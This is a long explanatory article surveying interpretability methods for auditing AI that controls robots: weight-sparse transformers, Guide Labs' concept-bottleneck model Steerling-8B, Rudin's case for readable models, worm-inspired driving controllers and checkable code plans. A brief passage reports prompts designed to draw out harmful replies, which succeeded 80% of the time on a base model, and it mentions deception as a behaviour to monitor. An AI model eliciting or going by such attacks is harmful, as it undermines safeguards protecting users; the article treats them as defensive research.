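A reader can use this formula to predict two ways to break the model. Since $m$ includes brackets unrelated to the list, a few stray ones in an earlier comment should raise $d$. When the researchers added such a comment, the model closed a flat list with two brackets. Since $n$ is in the denominator, a very long nested list should dilute the signal until $d$ is too small. In tests of the complete model rather than the extracted circuit, the model did fail on long lists, and its failures tracked the weakening signal. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

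This is the paper's best evidence that inspecting a model's internals can predict a fault. A tester might have tried long lists by chance, but the researchers tried them because of what they found in the circuit. If a robot's controller averaged a "hand nearby" signal over everything in view, it could miss a hand in a cluttered kitchen for the same reason. An examiner who had read the circuit would know to test cluttered kitchens. The result for dense models is harder to interpret, because they also fail on long lists but might not use the same average.

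The account of this circuit is also less complete than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other components with 1,217 more. They removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, which they warn can hide superposition. They only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and another uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

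### How much simpler the circuits are

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python equally well. Across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits even smaller but the predictions worse.

Making the model larger can improve its predictions and shrink its circuits if the number of nonzero weights stays fixed. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and the model has more ways to arrange them. Longer training also improves predictions, but it generally enlarges the circuits.

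A small circuit may still cover only a narrow set of inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested models that OpenAI had released, including one with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. When the same task was worded differently, the sparse models used different circuits with little overlap. If this also holds for models that control robots, an examiner who had read the circuit for "hand me the cup" couldn't assume that it also handles "pass the cup over here".

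### Describing weights one at a time

Researchers found each of these circuits by first choosing a task, which doesn't suit an examiner who has to approve a machine for general use. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead tried to describe what individual weights, mainly in the MLPs, do on any input.

They set one weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model then looks at those places and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a function $f$, the researchers switch the weight off everywhere except where $f$ is true, and calculate how much of the damage this repairs:

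$$\mathrm{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\mathrm{off}} - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\mathrm{off}}$ is the loss with the weight off everywhere, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight on only where $f$ is true. A function $f$ passes if keeping the weight on only where $f$ is true removes at least 75% of the loss increase caused by turning it off everywhere, and keeping it on only where $f$ is false removes at most 25%. $f$ also can't be true at more than half of all positions, because a function that is nearly always true would remove almost all of the increase without explaining anything.

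Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have one short description that identifies what the weight is used for. Their strictest test requires a description to hold up reliably across ten fresh samples of text. The share of weights that pass is 15% in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's that was trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the two dense models. The gap between sparse and dense models is therefore more reliable than any one percentage, especially since the rates can change by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions.

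The method can also reveal structure that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model fires on numbers and could fairly be labeled "detects digits". It has nine nonzero input weights, including separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. In Drori's model, a neuron that fires on verbs of speech such as "whispered" also has weights that lower its activation for "thought" and "believed".

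Even by the highest estimate, most of the nonzero weights have no description. Some may have a role that the functions can't express, because the functions test only for particular nearby tokens, not for meaning. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested them on fresh samples of the same kind of text as the originals, but not on unfamiliar inputs.

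### What it costs

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference arises because AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On NVIDIA's H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't eliminate the difference, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

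For a robot, the computation needed to run the model may matter more than the computation needed to train it. An action module with about 8 milliseconds per cycle has little time for a hundredfold increase.

Interpreting circuits by hand is also slow. Each of the three took about a researcher-day, and the researchers had chosen them because they looked simple. In a comment on leogao's post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which announced the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours to produce enormous circuits, which people might need AI to interpret. They also say that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

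Researchers had difficulty keeping models with few connections readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. The action expert in π0 alone is several times that size.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Since sparse models are so expensive, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They train the sparse model alongside the dense one and connect the two with bridges, placed before every attention part and every MLP. At each point $i$, an encoder $f_i$ converts the dense model's activations $h_i^{d}$ into the sparse model's activations $h_i^{s}$, and a decoder $g_i$ converts them back. Training reduces the errors of both conversions:

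$$L_{\mathrm{bridge}} = \sum_i \Big[ \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),\, h_i^{s}\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),\, h_i^{d}\big) \Big]$$

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. Even if conversion is accurate at each point, the two models could still compute different things in between, so the training includes mixed runs. Each mixed run starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other, and its prediction should match the dense model's.

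The researchers tested bridges on two behaviours of a four-layer dense model. In a prompt with a double-quoted string, they moved the sparse model's classifier channel towards its value for a single quotation mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. They then tried to make the dense model treat a line ending in "return True" like one ending in "while True", which needs a colon. The probability of a colon also rose, but less.

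These are two hand-picked channels in a very small model, and the paper calls the results preliminary. A bridge also reintroduces the imperfect second network that SAEs rely on. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by bridging only a narrow, important set of behaviours, such as deception, to support a model's safety case. For a kitchen robot, that set might be the arm's behaviour near people.

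They also propose building a series of readable models with abilities up to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, to learn which circuit patterns to look for in larger ones. This depends on sparse and dense models solving problems in similar ways, which *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) gives some reason to doubt. Sheng and Fu trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer with 416 million weights to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The connections in the two versions' circuits overlapped little, sometimes close to the level expected by chance. The same attention heads often appeared in both, but much of that agreement depended on how they broke ties between equally ranked heads. They trained the two versions separately, so the result doesn't count against bridges, which force the two models to correspond.

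### Cheaper ways to get simple circuits

Several groups have since looked for more efficient ways to get similar benefits. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) keeps the weights dense but allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Descriptions written by language models predicted with 87% accuracy when these neurons fire, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss. In 14 of 15 further examples, fewer than 50 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's prediction, with a median of 12. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 while keeping the loss constant requires an MLP only about 2.3 times as wide, which suggests that readable neurons may require only a moderately larger model. So far, these results are limited to a five-layer model that writes children's stories.

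Others start from a model that is already trained. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$. Each number computed between $A$ and $B$ then depends on only a few inputs and affects only a few outputs, much like a neuron in a sparse model. They did this to all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and briefly retrained the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion needed less than 1% as much text as training that model. Both models have about a third of the usual number of nonzero weights, so they are far denser than OpenAI's sparsest. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, but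 replaced only one matrix.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) simplifies attention, which attribution graphs leave unexplained. The method continues training a finished model with a penalty on every link that lets one token use information from another, and adjusts the penalty to keep the loss close to its original level. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, kept 0.44% of its links while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for individual tasks in the retrained models had up to 100 times fewer connections. The larger backbones in open VLAs are also this size, so this form of sparsity reaches the scale that robots use, although the MLPs stay as dense as before.

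*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) presents a method for shrinking the circuit for one chosen behaviour. The method cuts the least important connections, trains a small add-on to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining ones, and reverses the cut if accuracy or general language ability drops too far. In models with up to 4 billion weights, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those the best existing method found in the unchanged models. Nineteen were small enough to test every subset of their connections, and 11 of those had no superfluous connections.

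The units here are whole attention heads and MLPs, so a short diagram can still leave out a great deal of computation inside each one. The small circuit is also part of the retrained model, and the original may work differently. If an examiner retrained a robot arm's model to condense the circuit that slows the arm near a hand, the operator would have to install the retrained model, or somebody would have to show that the original model slows the arm for the same reason.

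## Routing a language model's output through named concepts

A weight-sparse transformer has fewer connections to follow, but researchers still have to work out after training what each neuron stands for. The company Guide Labs instead chooses the meanings before training. It lists concepts that people can recognise, labels the training text with them, and trains a language model to express its internal state in terms of those concepts just before it produces output.

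Guide Labs published *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* in June 2026, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues published a longer version under the same title that August. They argue that an explanation is reliable only if the model was trained to make it true. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it doesn't push a model to arrange its activations in units that mean something to people. Looking for such units afterwards assumes a structure that training never encouraged. For example, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different random starting points find different features in the same model.

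They add that two models with nearly the same accuracy can give contradictory explanations for the same input. This matters when the operator retrains a model, though it may not bother an auditor who has to explain only one particular model. A fixed list of concepts would at least let the auditor check both versions against the same concepts.

Explanations found after training can still be right. Nobody trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to have features for Texas, yet the swap with California features showed that its answer depended on them. Madsen and colleagues accept that methods for finding such explanations can succeed, but argue that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will.

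They call a model inherently interpretable if its training secures five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the parts that the explanation names help to compute the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how the output will change if someone alters one of those parts.
3. Validity: the alterations are of a kind that the model met in training.
4. Interpretation: the description of each part matches what the part carries.
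5. Coverage: the parts account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports what is left over.

One way to test how much "hot" influenced "slowly" in "The cup is hot, so pass it slowly" is to blank out "hot". Most language models weren't trained on blanks, so this may not be a valid test of the word's influence. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in tokens that were blanked out at random. It also writes by filling in blocks of 64 blanks, so it can process a blank as missing information.

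### Labelling the training text

A concept bottleneck is a layer that expresses a model's internal state as amounts of named concepts before the model computes its output. Koh and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for image classifiers. For example, a classifier could estimate features such as the colour of a bird's wings, then identify the species from those estimates alone. Training such a model requires examples labelled with the concepts, and nobody had labelled a trillion tokens of text this way.

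Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to create a list of named concepts and label text with them. Atlas cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly a paragraph or so long, and a language model wrote short tags for each chunk. Atlas sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model then named the remaining clusters, and the system merged near-duplicates. With some separate labels for things like tone, the final list has 33,732 entries, such as "gradient descent optimization" and "Mediterranean cuisine". A smaller model used the list to label about 11 billion chunks.

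To check that the names mean something to people, Madsen and colleagues showed nine annotators the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts, without the names. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison of names for 34 concepts, those from Atlas scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, while those written by people scored 3.50. The names are therefore about as good as people would produce, but some of the concepts are vague.

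### Three channels that add up

The concept layer sits between the transformer and the output. It takes the transformer's final internal state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers, and divides it into three channels:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The known channel $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of the named concepts. Each concept $i$ has a fixed direction $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The discovered channel $\hat{u}$ works the same way, with directions $U_j$ and activations $u_j$. Its 101,196 concepts have no labels in advance, and the model forms them during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other two channels leave out. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts for each token.

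To score a possible token $y$, the model multiplies the state, number by number, with a list $W_y$ that belongs to that token, and adds up the products. This operation is linear, so the score of the whole is the sum of the scores of its parts:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Here is an invented example in which the model has to continue "The cup is hot, so pass it" and only two words are possible:

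| Channel | Activation | Adds to "slowly" | Adds to "quickly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept "safety advice" | 0.8 | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 | 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4 |
| Named concept "hot drinks" | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| A discovered concept | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 | 0.6 × 3.0 = 1.8 |
| Residual | – | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total score | | 4.2 | 2.5 |

These scores give "slowly" a probability of 85%. If an examiner sets only "safety advice" to zero, the scores become 2.2 and 2.9, and the probability of "slowly" falls to 33%. The examiner can calculate this from the table without running the model again, as the agreement condition requires.

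The suppression also raised the score of "quickly", because the concept had been lowering it. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" also became more likely. They therefore subtract only the positive contributions. In the example, "quickly" then stays at 2.5 and "slowly" has a probability of 43%. Their full method also pushes the state away from the concept inside the transformer, and the effect of that can't be predicted by simple addition.

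The three channels would add up to the exact score even if every label were wrong, because the residual is defined as whatever the other two leave out. An SAE with its error term has the same property. The sum is informative only if the concepts account for most of the score and their names are accurate, so Guide Labs trains for both.

The training program compares the activations of the named concepts with the labels from Atlas. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the program combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at the chunk's blanked-out tokens:

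$$k_c^{\mathrm{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

A high activation at one token is enough to satisfy the label. Another part of the objective trains the discovered channel to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts don't account for, and a third penalises correlation between the discovered and known channels. The program also randomly drops parts of the residual so the model can't rely on it too heavily.

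### What the layer costs

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of smaller models to measure the downside of adding the concept layer: next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. They describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list for these models span a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of those budgets.

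Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. One reason to expect this is that the list of concepts stays the same length while the transformer grows, so the layer makes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Predictions improved faster with compute in the models that had the layer, but they attribute this to the burden that such a long list puts on the smallest models. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 they had forecast from the smaller models.

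Directly measuring how the concept layer affects performance at full size would require an otherwise identical Steerling-8B without the layer. Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models, all trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while the six other models average about 58%. It beats LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, scores 61.8% with about twice the compute. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA.

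The layer may not have caused these gaps. The training text contained little mathematics and code, and the program blanked out too many tokens late in the first stage of training, which hurt the model's general knowledge. The comparison shows that a model with this layer can be useful at 8 billion weights, but not how much of the gaps is due to the layer rather than these other differences.

### How much passes through named concepts

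To see whether the concepts do the work, Madsen and colleagues measure what share of a token's score comes from the concept channels:

$$\mathrm{share} = \frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

The share averaged 87.6% before instruction training and 89.3% after it, but it counts discovered concepts as well as named ones. In the example, the share for "slowly" is 3.7 out of 4.2, or 88%, while the named concepts alone supply only 67%. Another model could reach 88% with almost nothing from its named concepts, so the published share is an upper limit on their contribution. The split between named and discovered concepts matters for an audit because someone would have to interpret the discovered ones after training, as with SAE features.

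Madsen and colleagues also asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the name of each named concept fits the tokens that the concept makes more likely. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 before instruction training, where 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means that they mostly do. In the smaller models, this score and the concepts' share of the output both tended to rise with compute. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models are better at detecting the labelled concepts and keeping them distinct from the discovered ones, while training on more text makes the concepts match their names more closely. If these trends hold at larger scales, models of this kind should become easier to interpret as they improve, at least by these measures.

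### What the sum leaves out

The most basic limitation is that the sum shows how the concepts produced a token, but not how the transformer's 32 layers activated those concepts. If the kitchen arm had a concept layer, an examiner might learn that "hand nearby" slowed it down, but not whether a hand or a red sleeve had activated the concept.

Guide Labs doesn't claim otherwise. Madsen and colleagues say their guarantee covers specific questions, not every neuron or attention head. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) partly address this in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They move an input token gradually from a blank to its actual value and add up the effect on a concept's activation. This would help with the sleeve because it estimates which parts of the input mattered, although it doesn't show how the model combined them.

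The names may also be wrong. A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable when the concepts don't cause its decisions. Every active concept does add to the scores, which answers part of the objection. But a concept can affect the output exactly as stated and still encode information that its name doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Researchers call this leakage, and an examiner who saw only the name would miss it.

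To limit leakage, the training program often replaces the model's estimates of the named concepts with the true labels, so that the output stage learns to use the concepts as labelled. In an experiment on a smaller model, the match between concepts and names reached about 3.7 when the program kept using the true labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when it phased them out early. The model's predictions were equally good in both cases, so a developer who tracked only performance would have missed the difference.

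For Steerling-8B, the program phased out the true labels only in the last 150 billion tokens before instruction training, and the match remained. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) also reports that the model is good at detecting its named concepts in new text. A passage with the concept should rank above one without it about 96% of the time. Both results are encouraging, but neither would reveal a "sports" concept that also responds to gender, because such a concept could still detect sports and promote sporting words well.

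Another objection is that the decisive information may travel through unlabeled channels, such as the residual. The 2025 design had no residual, but when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model that way, its score on a test of everyday reasoning fell from about 36% to 31%, so they kept the residual. Guide Labs replies that removing it from the finished Steerling-8B has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that ordinary answers don't depend on it much, but a rare decision that does might not show up in a benchmark average.

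The discovered channel is a bigger gap, because it has three times as many concepts as the known channel and is trained to carry whatever the labels miss. The penalty on correlation discourages it from duplicating the named concepts, but the measured overlap still rose from about 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training, and Madsen and colleagues can only guess why. Even with no overlap, the channel wouldn't be safe to ignore, because it could contain a reaction to something nobody had thought to label, such as red sleeves.

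Editing the concepts does give developers some control. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) used prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, which worked on the base model 80% of the time. The rate fell to 29% when the developers suppressed the concepts behind a harmful reply or imposed the activation pattern for "I cannot help with that". Imposing a whole pattern shows that the layer can control the output, but not which concept caused the original reply. Because 29% of attempts still succeeded, the method could only be an extra safeguard for a machine that can injure people. Guide Labs says it has only begun to stress-test the method.

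The same work presents training documents that resemble a harmful reply as the sources of that reply. Madsen and colleagues more cautiously say that this search finds similar text but doesn't establish that the text caused the reply. An accident investigator could therefore use the search to find leads but not to assign blame.

### Other designs, and robots

Other concept-bottleneck language models involve different trade-offs. Madsen and colleagues mention a 2025 system by Sun and colleagues that uses small sets of concepts for particular tasks, such as "world" and "sport" for sorting news. Short lists are easier to check, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a bottleneck may discard information the task needs if the chosen concepts don't cover it. One design in the survey adds an unlabelled channel and trains it against an adversary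 that tries to detect the named concepts in it. This targets duplication more directly than a correlation penalty does, but, as with the penalty, the channel can still carry information that has no named concept.

PRISM, a 2026 model by Ley and colleagues, uses learned prototypes instead of named concepts. Madsen and colleagues describe each prediction as a mixture of a few prototypes, each corresponding to a group of similar training examples. An examiner would look at those examples instead of trusting a label, though someone would still have to decide what the examples have in common.

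Madsen and colleagues' review of such architectures includes models of proteins and single cells but no robot models, and they leave agents to future work. A robot version would need labels for scenes and movements, such as "hand within reach", while Atlas mostly labels document topics. The exact sum could also work in a VLA that outputs movements as tokens, as RT-2 did. In a VLA with an action expert, more nonlinear computation follows the backbone, so a concept layer in the backbone couldn't divide the movement into exact contributions.

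## Leaving physical control to a small network or a readable program

The methods described so far try to make a large model readable. Some researchers would rather not let the large model control the motors. It could still interpret instructions and suggest actions, but a neural network or ordinary program small enough for a person to read in full would move the machine.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

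The best-known argument for this view comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A black box is a model whose workings are either impossible for anyone to follow or kept secret by their owner. Rudin's main examples are models that inform decisions about bail, parole and medical care. Developers often explain such a model with a second, simpler one that imitates it. Rudin argues that the imitation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, a user can't tell which explanations come from the 10% of cases where they disagree.

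Even an imitation with nearly identical outputs may compute them differently. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions using race, and a judge who read the second model would wrongly conclude that the original uses race too.

Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models are less accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. In criminal justice, three rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial model that uses more than 130 factors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recounts Rudin's proposed policy that nobody should use a black box for a decision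 that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

The argument about imitations applies most directly to methods that replace the original network with a second one, such as attribution graphs, which are built from replacement models. It is weaker against the circuit for closing a string, because researchers extracted that circuit from the model itself, and an explanation can leave out most of a model and still be right about one behaviour.

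The argument about accuracy is harder to apply to robots. Most of Rudin's evidence comes from data with meaningful entries, such as a person's age, whereas a robot's camera supplies pixels. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in vision, but thinks designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

### A driving controller modelled on a worm

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues tried to build a readable controller for a car. Their controller, called a neural circuit policy, is a very small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one moment to the next. Its wiring is modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In the worm, signals typically pass from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to motor neurons.

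In a forerunner of this work, *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) took the circuit that makes the worm move away from a tap and trained it to park a small rover. That circuit has 11 neurons and 28 synapses (connections). The driving controller keeps the worm's four layers but not its exact connections. *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (Hasani, 2020), the doctoral thesis behind the driving paper, gives the design rules. Each neuron connects to a set number of randomly chosen neurons in the next layer, and each connection is equally likely to be excitatory or inhibitory. The command neurons also connect to one another. The finished controller has 32 inputs, which serve as the sensory layer, 19 neurons and 253 synapses. The neurons are 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron,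 which sets the steering.

Each neuron follows an equation from Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{x}{\tau} + f(x, I)\,(A - x)$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's state, and the left-hand side is how fast it changes. The first term on the right pulls the state back towards zero, and the time constant $\tau$ sets how slowly this happens. The second term pulls the state towards a learned value $A$. The strength of that pull, $f$, depends on the inputs $I$ and on the current states of the neurons, and it is never negative in these controllers. Grouping the terms that contain $x$ gives

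$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left[\frac{1}{\tau} + f\right]x + fA, \qquad \tau_{\mathrm{sys}} = \frac{\tau}{1 + \tau f}$$

where $\tau_{\mathrm{sys}}$ is the time constant that the neuron has at that moment. Suppose $\tau$ is 1 second. With no input, $f$ is 0 and the state returns to zero with a time constant of 1 second. If a strong input raises $f$ to 4, the time constant falls to 0.2 seconds and the state heads for $0.8A$. The input therefore changes both where the neuron settles and how quickly it gets there, which is why these networks are called "liquid".

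The equation can also be used to prove that each neuron's state stays within a fixed range, set by zero and the values of $A$, however large the inputs become. Few large networks have such a proof. The bound rules out a runaway signal, but it doesn't guarantee that a car will stay on the road.

### Driving with 19 neurons

The researchers first compared networks on recordings of people driving around Boston. In Hasani's results, the 19-neuron controller had an average squared error of 3.22, compared with 3.17 for a standard recurrent network (an LSTM) with 64 units. A large convolutional network, the type often used for images, had an error of 4.28. When the team connected the 19 neurons at random or all to one another instead of following the wiring rules, the error rose to about 5.2. The errors varied widely between parts of the data, so these differences are uncertain, but the small controller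 was at least competitive.

The team then had each network steer a Toyota Prius on a private road at a constant speed of about 16 km/h. Each network drove five laps with clean camera images and two laps at each of three levels of added random noise. Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and recorded a crash. The small controller handled the noise considerably better than the larger networks.

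This doesn't show that it would do well on an unfamiliar road. *Neural Circuit Policies*, the team's notes on reproducing the work, explains that the private test track was narrower than public roads and had no lane markings, and that no network trained on public roads drove well on it. The team therefore retrained every network on recordings from the track. They also chose by hand which saved version of each network to test.

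Hasani plotted the activity of single neurons along the route to find out what they do. One interneuron was active in left turns and reacted faster there, while another was most active in right turns. One command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns. IST Austria's press release, *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), quotes Hasani as saying that the role of every cell in any driving decision can be identified.

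The plots are weaker evidence than that because they show when a neuron is active, much as a probe shows what information is present, but not what the neuron contributes to the steering. Hasani's team didn't switch off individual neurons in this controller to see how the steering changed. The controller has only 19 neurons, so an auditor could do this quickly and could also test every pair, which is an advantage over a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

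### What the small controller leaves unread

The controller's 32 inputs are features that a convolutional network computes from the camera image, not measurements such as the distance to the kerb. The team trained both networks together. The convolutional layers have 79,420 learned parameters and the 19-neuron controller has 1,065, so about 99% of the learned parameters are outside the part that a person can read.

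The team examined the convolutional layers with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. The maps suggested that the system with the small controller relied on the road's horizon, while the others relied more on the roadside or on inconsistent regions. Rudin had objected to this kind of evidence because a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for a photo of a dog are nearly the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

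An examiner might therefore trace a sharp left turn back to the seventeenth input and still not know whether that input represents the edge of the road or the shadow of a tree. The track runs through a forest, so the team drew artificial shadows on the training images to prepare the networks for real ones.

The task is also narrow. The controller only steers, and Lechner and colleagues removed lane changes, crossings and congestion from the Boston recordings. They present the controller as a component for specific parts of a self-driving system. A kitchen arm has to find objects it hasn't seen before and follow spoken requests, and these tests give no evidence that 19 neurons could do that.

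### From liquid controllers to language models

Later work on liquid networks has mostly made them faster and larger. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) describes closed-form versions, which use a single calculation instead of solving the equation step by step. They were as accurate as the originals and needed much less computation. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) uses the equation as a gate inside an attention network, partly because it dampens noise.

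Some of the researchers behind the driving controller later founded Liquid AI, which makes language models. Its LFM2 models have between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters, and *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* calls their architecture "liquid-inspired". The smallest has about 330,000 times as many parameters as the driving controller. A model that large can still be efficient, but a person can't look at every neuron in it, and the original claim to readability depended on that. An auditor would need the same tools for an LFM2 model as for any other language model.

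### Plans that a checker can read

A language model can also leave control to a readable program that it writes, as in Code as Policies. It can instead write a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that the robot goes through repeatedly so that it can change course when a condition changes. A third option is a formal plan that lists each action with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. Simpler controllers then carry out the steps.

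Take the request "Hand me the cup". An engineer has defined the three actions below in advance, and the language model chooses their order:

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | The gripper is empty and the cup is in reach | The robot holds the cup |
| Carry the cup to the person | The robot holds the cup | The cup is near the person |
| Open the gripper | The robot holds the cup and the person grips it | The gripper is empty |

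A checking program starts with a list of what is true now (the gripper is empty and a cup is in reach) and updates it after each action. The first two actions pass. The third fails because it requires the person to be gripping the cup, and nothing has made that true. The checker rejects the plan before the arm moves, and the model has to add a step that waits for the person's grip. Catching this mistake requires no information about the model's internals.

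But it relies on the robot's perception being correct. If the vision software mistakes a red sleeve resting against the cup for a gripping hand, the condition is met and the arm drops the cup while following a valid plan. The plan also doesn't show why the model chose this cup over the one beside it. The checker enforces only the rules that someone wrote. Nothing in the table limits the arm's speed, so something else, such as a separate safety filter, would have to do so.

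A log of the run can at least make perception errors easier to find afterwards. In the *CaP-X* experiments (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), models often added lines to their programs that printed where the software had located each object, or compared the heights of two blocks to confirm that one was on top of the other. An accident investigator could compare those numbers with the camera images. A VLA provides no equivalent record unless someone trains a probe to extract one.

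### How well the programs work

Fu and colleagues asked 12 models to write programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. Seven of the researchers also wrote and debugged programs for the tasks, which succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. None of the models matched this when they had one attempt and only basic functions.

The models did better when people supplied larger building blocks, such as a single function for a whole grasp. Larger blocks also make a program shorter and easier to read, but they restrict what the robot can do and move more of its behaviour into software that a reader of the program doesn't see. Success also depended on perception. The program received exact object positions from the simulator in the most favourable setting, but had to call vision models in the others. Fu and colleagues note that errors in perception and control can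 make a correct program fail. The vision models are neural networks that nobody reads, which leaves the same gap as in the driving controller.

Most models succeeded more often when they could see error messages and printed results and then write a new program. They could often recover from coding mistakes and failed grasps. A system that combined this feedback with several models' suggestions and a library of reusable functions matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

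The approach also works on real hardware. Fu and colleagues trained a small open model with 7 billion weights to write better programs by rewarding success in simulation. On a real arm, its programs lifted a cube in 84% of 25 trials and stacked cubes in 76%, up from 24% and 12%. Human-written programs succeeded in 92% and 84%.

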